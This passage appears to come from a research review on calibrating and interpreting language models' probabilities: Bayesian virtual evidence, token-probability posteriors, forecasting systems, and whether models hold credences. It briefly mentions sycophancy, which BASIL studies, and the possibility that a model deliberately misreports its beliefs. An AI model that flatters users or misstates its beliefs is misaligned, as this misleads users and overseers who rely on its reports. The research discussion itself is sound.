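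Finally, the user can leave the ratios unchanged and recalibrate the posterior against outcomes, using any of the methods described earlier. This corrects errors the cases share, including those caused by dependence between pieces of evidence. But a posterior of 99.8% may come from five inflated ratios in one case and from one conclusive test in another, and a single recalibration map lowers both equally, although only the first is too high.

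### Uncertain observations as virtual evidence

Sometimes a language model is used to report an observation, such as whether a patient's letter mentions a fever. The report may go to a Bayesian network, which is a set of variables linked by arrows, with a table of conditional probabilities for each variable. Setting "fever" to "yes" in the network would treat the model's reading as certain.

Judea Pearl's method of virtual evidence avoids this. It adds a new variable for the report itself, with a table that gives the probability of this report if the patient has a fever and if not. Only the ratio of the two matters. Suppose the model is four times as likely to report a fever when there is one (0.8 against 0.2), and that 90% of patients with influenza and 10% of other patients have a fever. The likelihood ratio for influenza is then

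(0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2)/(0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.74/0.26 = 2.8

If the fever had been certain, the ratio for influenza would have been 9. This is the upper limit, since a report of a fever can't be stronger evidence of influenza than the fever itself. If the model were overconfident and its report had a ratio of 99 instead of 4, the ratio for influenza would rise only to 8.3.

Leonelli recommends virtual evidence for this reason, in a proposal to use Bayesian networks to check and combine what language models extract from documents. Leonelli considers it still an open problem under what conditions token probabilities can supply the required ratios.

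*MoBayes* (2026), a system for conversations about medical symptoms, avoids the problem by using fixed levels of confidence. For an uncertain report of a symptom, it replaces the symptom's probability under each disease with

c × P(symptom | disease) + (1 − c)

The confidence c is 1 for a clear statement and 0.80 for one labelled "likely". In this formula, c = 0.80 means that the report is five times as likely if the patient has the symptom as if they don't. In the fever example, a "likely" fever has a ratio of 0.92/0.28 = 3.3. The model does not have to output a calibrated probability, but the designer has to choose the levels well.

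Entering a posterior as virtual evidence makes the network count the base rate twice. If a classifier's 0.8 for fever already reflects how common fever is, the user needs to divide out that base rate first. The terminology makes this mistake easier because "soft evidence" has two meanings. *Patient-level Information Extraction by Consistent Integration of Textual and Tabular Evidence* (2025), which combines neural networks' predictions with a Bayesian network, notes that some writers use the term for virtual evidence. In the term's other sense, the number sets the variable's new probability and overrides the network's prior.

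### Posteriors and likelihoods from token probabilities

Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, tested a way to turn the probabilities of phrases into a posterior over states of the world. It has five steps:

1. The analyst lists the possible states, such as "urgent", "routine" and "too little information", and decides in advance which phrases express each one.
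2. The model receives the evidence, and a program multiplies token probabilities to get the probability of each phrase.
3. The program adds up the phrases for each state. If "urgent review" has 0.45 and "immediate escalation" has 0.15, the urgent state gets 0.60.
4. It sets aside the probability of all other phrases, rescales the rest to sum to 1, and takes the logarithm of each state's probability divided by that of a reference state.
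5. It applies a linear map with added constants, fitted on cases with known posteriors, and converts the result back into probabilities. In Dixon's illustration, 0.60 on urgent phrases becomes a posterior of 0.51.

Rescaling in the fourth step can magnify errors. Dixon proves that if the errors in the phrase probabilities total e, and the listed states hold at least m of the probability, then the total error after rescaling is at most 2e/m, provided e is less than m. An error of 0.03 can therefore grow to at most 0.075 if m is 0.8, and to at most 0.30 if m is 0.2.

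The main test used simulated cases with three states and exactly known posteriors. For each of two older OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini, Dixon fitted the map on 240 cases and tested it on 100 others. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the estimated and exact posteriors was 0.039 for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.037 for GPT-4o mini. This divergence is 0 when two distributions are identical, and about as large as these averages between a 50:50 forecast and a 75:25 forecast. Dixon also drew a region around each estimate that was meant to contain the exact posterior 90% of the time. It did so in 94% of the test cases for GPT-4.1 mini and 90% for GPT-4o mini.

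The raw phrase probabilities would have been useless for this purpose. Their spread over the states had almost no correlation with the spread of the exact posterior (−0.001). After calibration, the correlation was 0.74. In an example from a companion paper, *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026), the raw probabilities fell almost entirely on one state although the reference posterior favoured another. Calibration corrected much of this error.

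Dixon read each case five times and kept the readings together as one case. Variation between them accounted for less than 2% of the squared error on the log-ratio scale, so the five readings mostly shared the same error. Multiplying them as if they were independent pieces of evidence would have made that error far larger.

When the prompt was paraphrased, the estimate stayed within a preset margin in 94% of trials for one model and 100% for the other. These figures fell to 71% and 81% when the evidence was moved ahead of the definitions of the states, so a map fitted with one prompt layout may not work for another.

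The map reproduces posteriors that include the prior of the simulated cases. Anyone with a different prior would have to divide out the simulated cases' prior, as with any other posterior. Posteriors are seldom known for real cases, which is a larger obstacle. A user could fit the map to outcomes instead, but would probably need many more cases, because one outcome gives less information about a case than its exact posterior.

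Dixon also compared token probabilities with stated ones on 200 short commentaries about financial markets, which the models sorted into four categories. The most probable category was correct 88.5% of the time with token probabilities and 81.5% with stated ones, and token probabilities had a Brier score 0.144 lower.

*Depth or Description?* reports similar results. The researchers pooled four models' token probabilities for whether each of 101 animals had each of 15 attributes. A forecast based only on how common each attribute was had a log loss of 0.573, and the pooled probabilities had a log loss 0.273 lower. They also had a lower log loss than the models' pooled stated percentages, although their ECE was slightly higher (0.095 against 0.089).

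The paper recommends using such a value as a starting estimate and updating it with labelled cases. For example, a user could give a token probability of 0.8 the weight of 10 observations, so that it counts as 8 positives out of 10. If 8 of 20 labelled cases are positive, the new estimate is (8 + 8)/(10 + 20) ≈ 0.53. The weight should reflect how reliable the model's values have been on similar questions.

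### Choosing questions with a model's likelihoods

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model's probabilities to decide which question to ask next. In one test, a version of Twenty Questions, the system has to identify something, such as a famous person, from the answers to its questions.

Choudhury and colleagues found that the model's own distribution over candidates made a poor prior. It put most of its probability on a few candidates, even with careful prompting and a high temperature. As the game went on, the model also kept proposing candidates that earlier answers had ruled out. They therefore use this distribution only to suggest candidates. The system removes any candidate for which the model gives one of the earlier answers too low a probability, and treats the rest as equally likely.

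The likelihoods do come from the model's distribution over answers, for example the probability of "Yes" to "Is this person European?" if the person is Elvis Presley. This is an easier judgement than naming the right person out of thousands. For each possible question, the system then computes the expected information gain:

H[average answer distribution] − average of H[answer distribution for each candidate]

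H is entropy, as in semantic entropy. In the paper's illustration, "Is this person European?" has a gain of 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80, because it splits the candidates almost evenly and the answer for each one is clear. Asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal has a gain of only 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01, because the answer is nearly as hard to predict and knowing who the person is would barely help.

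This method raised the success rate at Twenty Questions by an average of 37.4 percentage points over prompting the model directly, and never lowered it. The result shows that a model's likelihoods can be good enough for choosing questions, but not that they give accurate posteriors, because the system never multiplies them. Suppose ten answers each have a probability of 0.95 under one candidate and 0.6 under another. Multiplying the likelihoods would favor the first candidate by a factor of about 100, but the system treats both as equally likely if they pass the check. This prevents errors in the likelihoods from compounding, but it also discards evidence.

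The advantage may also be smaller with newer models, because reasoning made them much more consistent in the animal game that Filbry and colleagues based on this method.

### Updates based on stated judgements

Other systems, mainly for forecasting, ask the model to describe the strength of the evidence in words or ratings. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a prior based on historical data, or on a model's background knowledge if there are no such data. The model then reads each piece of evidence without seeing the rest and labels how strongly it supports or opposes each possible outcome. A fixed table converts the labels into likelihoods. "Strong support" means the evidence has a probability of 0.85 if the outcome is true and 0.15 if it is false, a ratio of 5.7.

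For questions where several outcomes can be true, a program computes

ln(posterior odds) = ln(prior odds) + η Σᵢ wᵢ ln LRᵢ

The weights wᵢ depend on the type of evidence, and η, normally 1, strengthens or weakens all the evidence. LEAP also uses several of the remedies described above. It groups items that rely on the same source and keeps one from each group. The model judges each item up to ten times, and LEAP shrinks the ratio towards 1 if the judgements disagree. It also caps the ratio at about 20 for direct reports of a result and at about 200 for automatic checks.

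Chen and colleagues compared LEAP with putting all the evidence in a single prompt and asking the model for a forecast. Across 347 forecasting and research tasks, LEAP was more accurate with all five models. Its Brier score was better with three models and about the same with the other two. The table shows how GPT-5.4 mini did on 60 of the tasks when the researchers removed or changed parts of LEAP.

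| Method | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 0.269 | 0.184 |
| Single prompt with LEAP's prior, average of two forecasts | 0.250 | 0.147 |
| LEAP without the prior | 0.281 | 0.213 |
| LEAP without grouping by source | 0.230 | 0.158 |
| LEAP without repeated judgements | 0.222 | 0.122 |
| LEAP with η = 2 | 0.214 | 0.109 |
| LEAP | 0.206 | 0.088 |

The prior mattered most, and LEAP did worse than the single prompt without it. Grouping by source removed only about 15% of the evidence but cut the ECE from 0.158 to 0.088, as one would expect if duplicates had been making the forecasts overconfident. But with only 60 tasks, chance could explain much of this difference. Doubling η squares every ratio, turning 5.7 into 32, yet it made the forecasts only slightly worse. The caps and the small number of items per task, about four on average, may have limited the effect.

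LEAP does not calibrate its likelihood ratios. Chen and colleagues decided in advance which ratio to assign to each verbal label and used the same ratios for every model, although one model may output "strong support" where another would output "weak". Forecasts with known outcomes would show which ratio fits each label for a given model.

How the question is asked also matters. The forecasting system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) has the model rate from 0 to 10 how typical the evidence would be if an event were going to happen, and again if it were not. The program then derives a likelihood ratio from the two ratings. Asking the model directly for the logarithm of the ratio gave inflated values that often had the wrong sign, and always worked worse. The paper also describes raising the likelihoods to a power below 1 to counter overconfidence.

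### Recalibrating a prior without breaking the update

If a model supplies both the prior and the posterior, correcting only one of them changes the implied strength of the evidence. For example, a prior of 0.8 and a posterior of 0.9 correspond to odds of 4 and 9, so the implied likelihood ratio is 2.25. If recalibration lowers the prior to 0.5 and leaves the posterior unchanged, the implied ratio becomes 9.

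Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, address this problem in a study of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. They recalibrate stated priors with isotonic regression and multiply the odds of each posterior by the same factor as the odds of its prior:

new posterior odds = old posterior odds × (new prior odds/old prior odds)

In the example, the posterior odds become 9 × 1/4 = 2.25, which gives a posterior probability of 0.69 and preserves the ratio. The method needs labels only for the outcomes that the priors are about.

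They tested it on stated probabilities about how conversations would end, whether actions were moral and whether behaviour was acceptable in a given culture. Each model also stated the two likelihoods, so the researchers could compare its posterior with the one Bayes' rule implied. Before correction, and with no user opinion in the prompt, the typical gap between the two posteriors ranged from 0.20 for GPT-4o mini to 0.45 for Mistral 7B. On average across the models, recalibrating only the priors increased the squared gap, while also adjusting the posteriors reduced it.

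The correction reduced the average gap between the stated and implied posteriors without making the stated posteriors more consistent with the stated likelihoods. It multiplies the odds of both posteriors by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. Suppose the model in the example states likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.2, a ratio of 4. The implied posterior odds are 16 before the correction and 4 after it, while the stated posterior odds are 9 and 2.25. The implied odds are 1.78 times the stated odds in both cases, but the gap between the probabilities grows from 0.04 to 0.11. A smaller average gap must therefore come from moving some probabilities closer to 0 or 1, where the same difference in log-odds is a smaller difference in probability. The correction is still useful for fixing a bad prior, but it leaves a bad likelihood ratio unchanged.

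### Priors elicited from models

A researcher could use a model's background knowledge to set a prior instead of interviewing experts. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 questions about population statistics, such as the share of people in a country with high blood pressure. For each question, eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced an estimate and an interval meant to contain the true value with 95% probability.

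The intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. Larger models did better, but more reasoning did not consistently help. Hobor and colleagues cite a similar result from OpenEstimate, which tested six leading models and found that their priors were often inaccurate and overconfident.

An interval that is too narrow gives the prior too much weight. Suppose a model estimates that 18% of a group has some condition, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and a survey of 150 people then finds 40%, with a standard error of 4 points. Treating both as normal distributions gives a posterior mean of 22%. With a more realistic standard deviation of 10 points for the prior, the posterior mean is 37%.

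The researchers corrected the intervals with conformal prediction. On 30% of the questions, they divided each error by the width of the stated interval. They then used roughly the 95th percentile of these ratios to rescale the intervals for the other questions. Coverage came close to 95% for most combinations of model, effort and subject. The estimates at the centre of the intervals stayed the same, so the correction widened the priors without making them more accurate. The user also still has to choose the shape of the prior distribution, because an interval does not determine it.

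A model's prior and its likelihood ratios can both be wrong. *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (2023) illustrates this by comparing 100 responses from a language model with the estimates of 553 clinicians. Both the model and the clinicians estimated the probability of a disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. The table gives the median estimates for a case of possible pneumonia and the likelihood ratios they imply.

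| | Reference | Model | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 25–42% | 72% | 80% |
| After a positive result | 46–65% | 95% | 95% |
| After a negative result | 10–19% | 25% | 50% |
| Implied ratio, positive result | 2.6 | 7.4 | 4.8 |
| Implied ratio, negative result | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.25 |

The model's prior was closer to the reference range than the clinicians' prior, but its implied likelihood ratios were further from the reference values for both test results. Replacing the model's prior would therefore not be enough to correct its posterior. With a prior of one third, the model's ratio gives a 79% probability of pneumonia after a positive test, whereas the reference ratio gives 56%.

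## Is a calibrated score the model's own degree of belief?

A user may adopt a probe's calibrated score of 0.8 as a credence even if the model believes nothing, as with the barometer in the first section. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) gives the similar example of tracks in the snow, which carry information about the local wildlife even though the snow knows nothing about it.

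Calling 0.8 the model's own credence claims more than that the score is calibrated. It implies that some state of the model represents the answer as probably right and helps determine what the model does. A spreadsheet of the model's past accuracy in each subject would also supply a calibrated score, but nobody would call its entries the model's beliefs.

### What researchers claim when they attribute credences

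Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, defend three claims:

- Researchers who write that a model is 75% confident generally mean it literally.
- It is plausible that models have credences, but the evidence is inconclusive.
- Even if models have credences, current techniques may fail to track them, so the published attributions could be generally false.

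Researchers who describe a model's "confidence" may mean the word literally, or they may use it only as shorthand for a useful signal. Keeling and Street reject the second reading because the researchers often say that they want honest models. Lin and colleagues, for example, warned that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person. This would not matter to a user who only wanted a useful signal, so the warning makes sense only if the model has a confidence of its own that the imitation could misrepresent.

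The natural argument that language models have credences is that credences best explain what the models can do, such as navigating a simulated environment through text commands. Keeling and Street don't think this is enough, since statistical patterns in language might explain the same ability. Probes that predict truth from a model's activations add some support, but they would also work if the model had desires whose strength happened to correlate with truth. Even if the model represents truth, that representation need not come in degrees, as credences do.

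Keeling and Street's case against the measuring techniques starts with stated confidence. A model samples its words at random, so any report is one of several it could have given, and whether the report matches the credence is a matter of chance. Repeated sampling reduces this problem, but the share of each answer depends on the temperature and on any rule that excludes unlikely tokens. Keeling and Street accept that a temperature of 1 with no exclusions is a principled choice, because it reproduces the distribution that the model learned. They also note that a person's reports may vary around a stable credence. But they say there is still no account of why the shares should reflect a credence at all.

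### From the probability of "Yes" to a credence

Token probabilities have a different problem. They belong to words, whereas credences belong to propositions, so a researcher needs a principle that connects the two. Equating the credence with the probability of "Yes" leaves out "sure" and "absolutely". A better candidate adds up all the affirmative answers and rescales, as with P(True):

cr(p) = P(affirm)/(P(affirm) + P(deny))

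Keeling and Street reject this formula too, because it discards answers such as "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the proposition. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.30 to affirmative answers, 0.02 to denials and 0.60 to "probably". The formula gives a credence of 0.94, although the most likely answer is a hedge. Including hedges would mean combining the probability of each word with the degree of confidence it expresses, and there is no obvious way to do that. The formula's result also changes when the researcher rewords the question.

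Hofweber and colleagues defend the same formula as a definition of credence. They divide "I am quite sure that p" into an assertion of p and a comment on the model's own state, and they exclude hedged answers to keep the strength of a belief separate from the way the model reports it. The division works less well for "probably" and "unsure", which contain no assertion of p. In their view, a model whose credences in p and not-p don't sum to 1 still has credences but is less rational for it. Their definition uses one wording, "Is it the case that p?", and gives no reason why a different number from another wording should count for less.

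Post-training creates a more serious difficulty, because rewarding only right answers pushes the probability of the likelier answer towards 1 even when the evidence for it is weak. The formula then gives a credence close to 1. Hofweber and colleagues say that their account covers only beliefs revealed in answers and would fail for a model that lies. If a model always gives the likelier answer, its probability of assent also stops reflecting the strength of its belief, even though the model is not lying.

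### Four conditions for a belief inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for beliefs in the activations instead. Researchers can elicit a person's credences with bets, but a model cannot collect its winnings and may not want them. On the other hand, researchers can read and alter everything inside it. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

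- *Accuracy*: it separates true from false statements on subjects where the model should know the answer.
- *Coherence*: its values roughly obey logic and the probability axioms, and stay the same when a sentence is rephrased.
- *Uniformity*: one method of reading it works across subjects.
- *Use*: the model relies on it, as an agent relies on a belief, to determine its output.

Answer-token probabilities are often accurate, and researchers read them the same way for every subject. They are less coherent, as the audit of Qwen's yes-or-no answers showed. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, also found that several standard ways of measuring uncertainty did not yield coherent beliefs. The model uses these probabilities in a trivial sense, since they determine the next token. But a belief that it is raining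 should also affect whether the model recommends an umbrella. The probability of "Yes" after a question about rain arises only when someone asks that question, so it cannot itself guide the recommendation, and at most the two depend on a common state.

Probes can be accurate on familiar subjects, and close to coherent when their training labels are coherent. Their weak point is uniformity across different kinds of statements. They lose calibration on new subjects, and Herrmann and Levinstein cite Marks and Tegmark's finding that the direction separating true from false differed even between statements about cities and their negations. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this as weak evidence against a single representation of truth, and add that better tools might reveal one system behind the different directions.

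### What a probe might detect instead of truth

Researchers need settled facts to train and test a probe, and many other properties coincide with truth on those facts. Herrmann and Levinstein mention being easy to verify online and being believed by most Westerners. Requiring coherence does not rule out that a probe tracks one of these properties instead of truth, because popular opinions can also be largely consistent.

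Their earlier experiments show that high accuracy can be misleading. The probes that failed on negated sentences classified more than 80% of common facts correctly before negations were added, but only 40% to 60% afterwards. A probe that detected only whether "Paris" and "capital of France" belong together would fail in this way.

A probe may also track whether the model can answer a question instead of whether an answer is true, as Xi and colleagues' probes mostly did. A well-calibrated score from such a probe might correspond to a credence about the model's own ability, but not to a credence in a particular answer. To distinguish truth from such properties, researchers need cases where they differ, such as popular misconceptions, obscure truths, and right and wrong answers to the same question.

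A probe might also pick up information that the model doesn't use, which causal interventions can test. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, did this in 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model the beginning of a sentence, such as "The city of Riga is in", and shifted the activation at the last token forwards or backwards along a probe's direction. They then compared the effect on the log probability of the right ending, "Latvia", with the effect on a random ending of the same length. The extra effect on the right ending was 0.44 standard deviations for their own probe, 0.41 for an earlier probe called TTPD and 0.16 for a difference-of-means probe.

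These effects show that the directions affect the output, but not that they represent truth. TTPD moved the output almost as much as the new probe did, yet it classified statements less well and transferred poorly to other subjects. Shifting a model along a direction for "commonly believed" would presumably make "Latvia" more likely too.

### Statements the model knows nothing about

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad object mainly that ordinary probes place every statement somewhere between true and false. The training labels come from people's knowledge, which may differ from the model's. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that never encountered Bissau in training has no basis for treating it as false. A probe's score of 0.5 could mean either that the model is uncertain or that the probe cannot classify the statement.

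To create statements that no model could know about, the researchers invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They did the same for medicines and word meanings. Probes trained only on true and false statements often classified the invented ones confidently as true or false, even with a procedure that let them abstain. The researchers also built a probe that learned separate directions for true, false and neither, and did better on both familiar and unfamiliar subjects. Its "true" and "false" directions were not opposites, and together had an effective dimension of 1.93, compared with 1 for a single axis.

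A Bayesian can accept these results without giving up credences. Someone who has never heard of Staakess can still think it unlikely to be in Marbate, because most pairings of a city and a country are false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define "neither" as both the statement and its negation falling below a threshold of support. With a threshold of 0.8, coherent credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would count as "neither". A single number doesn't show how much evidence is behind it, and that amount differs between a fair coin and an unknown city even if both get 0.5. The "neither" direction may also respond to strange-looking words, and the researchers say that their invented statements need further validation as a substitute for missing knowledge.

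### Do coherence norms apply to language models?

Hofweber and colleagues argue that a base model, like a toaster, is neither rational nor irrational, because it has no contradictory beliefs to correct. A false belief is defective, but imagining something false is not a mistake. A base model's states serve to predict text, so a false representation that improves the predictions is not defective. Since the training text contradicts itself, a model that learned it well might even assign more than 0.5 to both a statement and its negation.

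Hofweber and colleagues argue that training for truthfulness changes this, because it gives the model's states the function of being true. Once truth is the goal, the accuracy argument for coherence applies. It relies on the fact that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is closer to the truth whatever the facts are. They concede that human feedback may reward only what the raters believe to be true. They also point out that a model trained first on contradictory text and then for truthfulness has been trained to meet two conflicting standards, so its contradictions need not be failures of reasoning.

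Herrmann and Levinstein would dispute the conclusion about base models. Evolution selected people for reproduction, and people came to track the truth because doing so helped them reproduce. A model trained to predict text could likewise form beliefs because they help with prediction. Hofweber and colleagues can reply that being useful does not make truth the purpose of a representation. If they are right, base models have no credences and post-trained models may have them, even though base models tend to have the better calibrated answer probabilities.

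The two papers also differ on updating. Hofweber and colleagues hold that Bayesian updating is not yet a norm for language models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for them. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model may temporarily update its beliefs on information in a prompt, but leave open what rules these updates should follow.

### Can a language model be ideally rational?

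Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that incoherence follows from the way language models choose words. Suppose A and B cannot both be true, and a model estimates the likelihoods of A, B and "A or B" in separate conversations. Its token probabilities are spread over three sets of answers:

| Probability of the answers | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
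| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each row is coherent. But if the model always outputs its most probable answer to each question, it will state 30% for A, 40% for B and 30% for "A or B", because two rows give 30% for "A or B". If it bet at these probabilities, it would pay $30 for a $100 bet on A and $40 for a $100 bet on B, sell a $100 bet on "A or B" for $30, and lose $40 whatever happened.

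Preferences can fail in the same way. Suppose a model gives the ranking ABC a probability of 0.4, and the rankings BCA, CAB and CBA 0.2 each. It will choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each with a probability of 0.6. A trader could charge it a small fee for each swap and bring it back to the option it started with.

A person who was unsure which row was right would average them and get 21%, 25% and 46%, which are coherent. A user can do the same by sampling many answers and averaging the stated figures. The incoherence in this example therefore comes from selecting one answer, not from the distribution. A model could also avoid it by working out the average while reasoning and then putting nearly all its probability on the answer "21%". Goldstein expects models to remain too uncertain for this, since spreading probability helps them predict varied text. However, reinforcement learning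 rewards models for concentrating probability on fewer answers.

Goldstein accepts that the barrier disappears when a model answers all the questions in one conversation, because it can fit each answer to the earlier ones. This suggests that beliefs might belong to the model in a particular context. Filbry and colleagues' tests fit that suggestion, since violations became much rarer within a conversation.

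Goldstein thinks human incoherence differs from a language model's, because we explain human lapses as noise or bias affecting underlying beliefs and desires, whereas token probabilities fully explain a model's outputs. Goldstein also denies that coherent internal representations would be beliefs, because they do not combine with desires to produce action. But a complete account of someone's neurons would also explain their behaviour, and we would still attribute beliefs to them if doing so predicted that behaviour more simply. Researchers can test whether attributing beliefs to language models predicts their behaviour more simply too.

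### Do stated probabilities predict decisions?

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models in one conversation for the probability that a patient had a disease, and in another whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability is the belief behind the decision, the decision should add no information, beyond that probability, about whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model states 30% for many patients but diagnoses the disease in some of them, and those patients are ill more often than the rest. Its decisions then use information that the 30% doesn't reflect.

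The researchers tested GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the model's decisions carried information about the illness that its stated probabilities did not. Taking the decisions into account reduced the error in predicting the illness by an average of 15% for Llama and 5% to 6% for the others. The decisions still carried extra information after the researchers recalibrated the stated probabilities with isotonic regression, so a better calibrated probability is not necessarily a better account of why a model acts.

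The researchers also tested whether choices shifted consistently towards actions suited to illness as the stated probability rose. Choices clearly met this condition in nine combinations, were consistent with a weaker version of it in six, and violated it in one. Yamin and colleagues prove that a model that passes both tests behaves like some nearly rational agent with the stated beliefs. A model could still pass both while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

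Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, do not assume that any one answer is the belief. They infer a hidden number z between 0 and 1 from some of a model's responses to a case and use it to predict the others. For a yes-or-no decision j, the prediction is

ln(P(yes)/P(no)) = aⱼ + bⱼ ln(z/(1 − z))

Nine models each gave 16 responses, 13 of them decisions, to 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, identifying the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For the most capable models, z ranked the unseen responses correctly in roughly 80% to 95% of comparisons. A single stated probability captured more than 90% of that predictive performance for the best models, but much less for weak models.

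Stronger models also treated equivalent decisions more consistently. A model should act above the same probability, 20%, whether it is told that threshold directly, offered a bet that wins four points or loses one, or told that a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the choice was a bet. These differences were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models examined in detail.

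These results partly answer Goldstein's challenge, since attributing a degree of belief helps predict what capable models do. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all of the results and still deny that the models believe anything. Someone who identifies a credence with its role in guiding behaviour has less reason to deny it. But both studies support stated probabilities, and neither tested whether answer-token probabilities or probe outputs predict decisions. Yamin and colleagues add that probes' training labels bring in outside information, which makes it harder to interpret a probe's output as the model's belief.

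### Beliefs of a model and of a conversation

A model can reason to different conclusions from the same prompt. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case five times, then drew several probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case came from differences in the reasoning. A credence may therefore be partly a property of the conversation, in which case no single number describes the model's credence about a case.

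Preferences for actions also change during reasoning. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), agents chose among four actions. Before any reasoning, the action an agent eventually took had an average probability of 0.34 (chance is 0.25). The agent's preferred action then changed six times on average before it settled on one. Around the time it settled, the uncertainty in its reported beliefs fell only from 0.39 to 0.34 bits. An action's probability is therefore a poor substitute for a credence about the world.

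*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme instability. Models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet secretly chose one of ten numbers or objects and answered yes-or-no questions about it. After each turn, the researchers asked in a separate branch of the conversation which one the model had chosen. The answer changed at least once in nearly every game, and in 11% to 100% of turns depending on the model and the game.

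However, a secret choice is more like an intention than a credence, and the visible conversation contained no record of it. Beliefs about the world can draw on knowledge in the weights, which are the same in every conversation. Smolin and Wilder found that responses given after one piece of reasoning still helped predict those given after another, though usually less well than responses given after the same reasoning.
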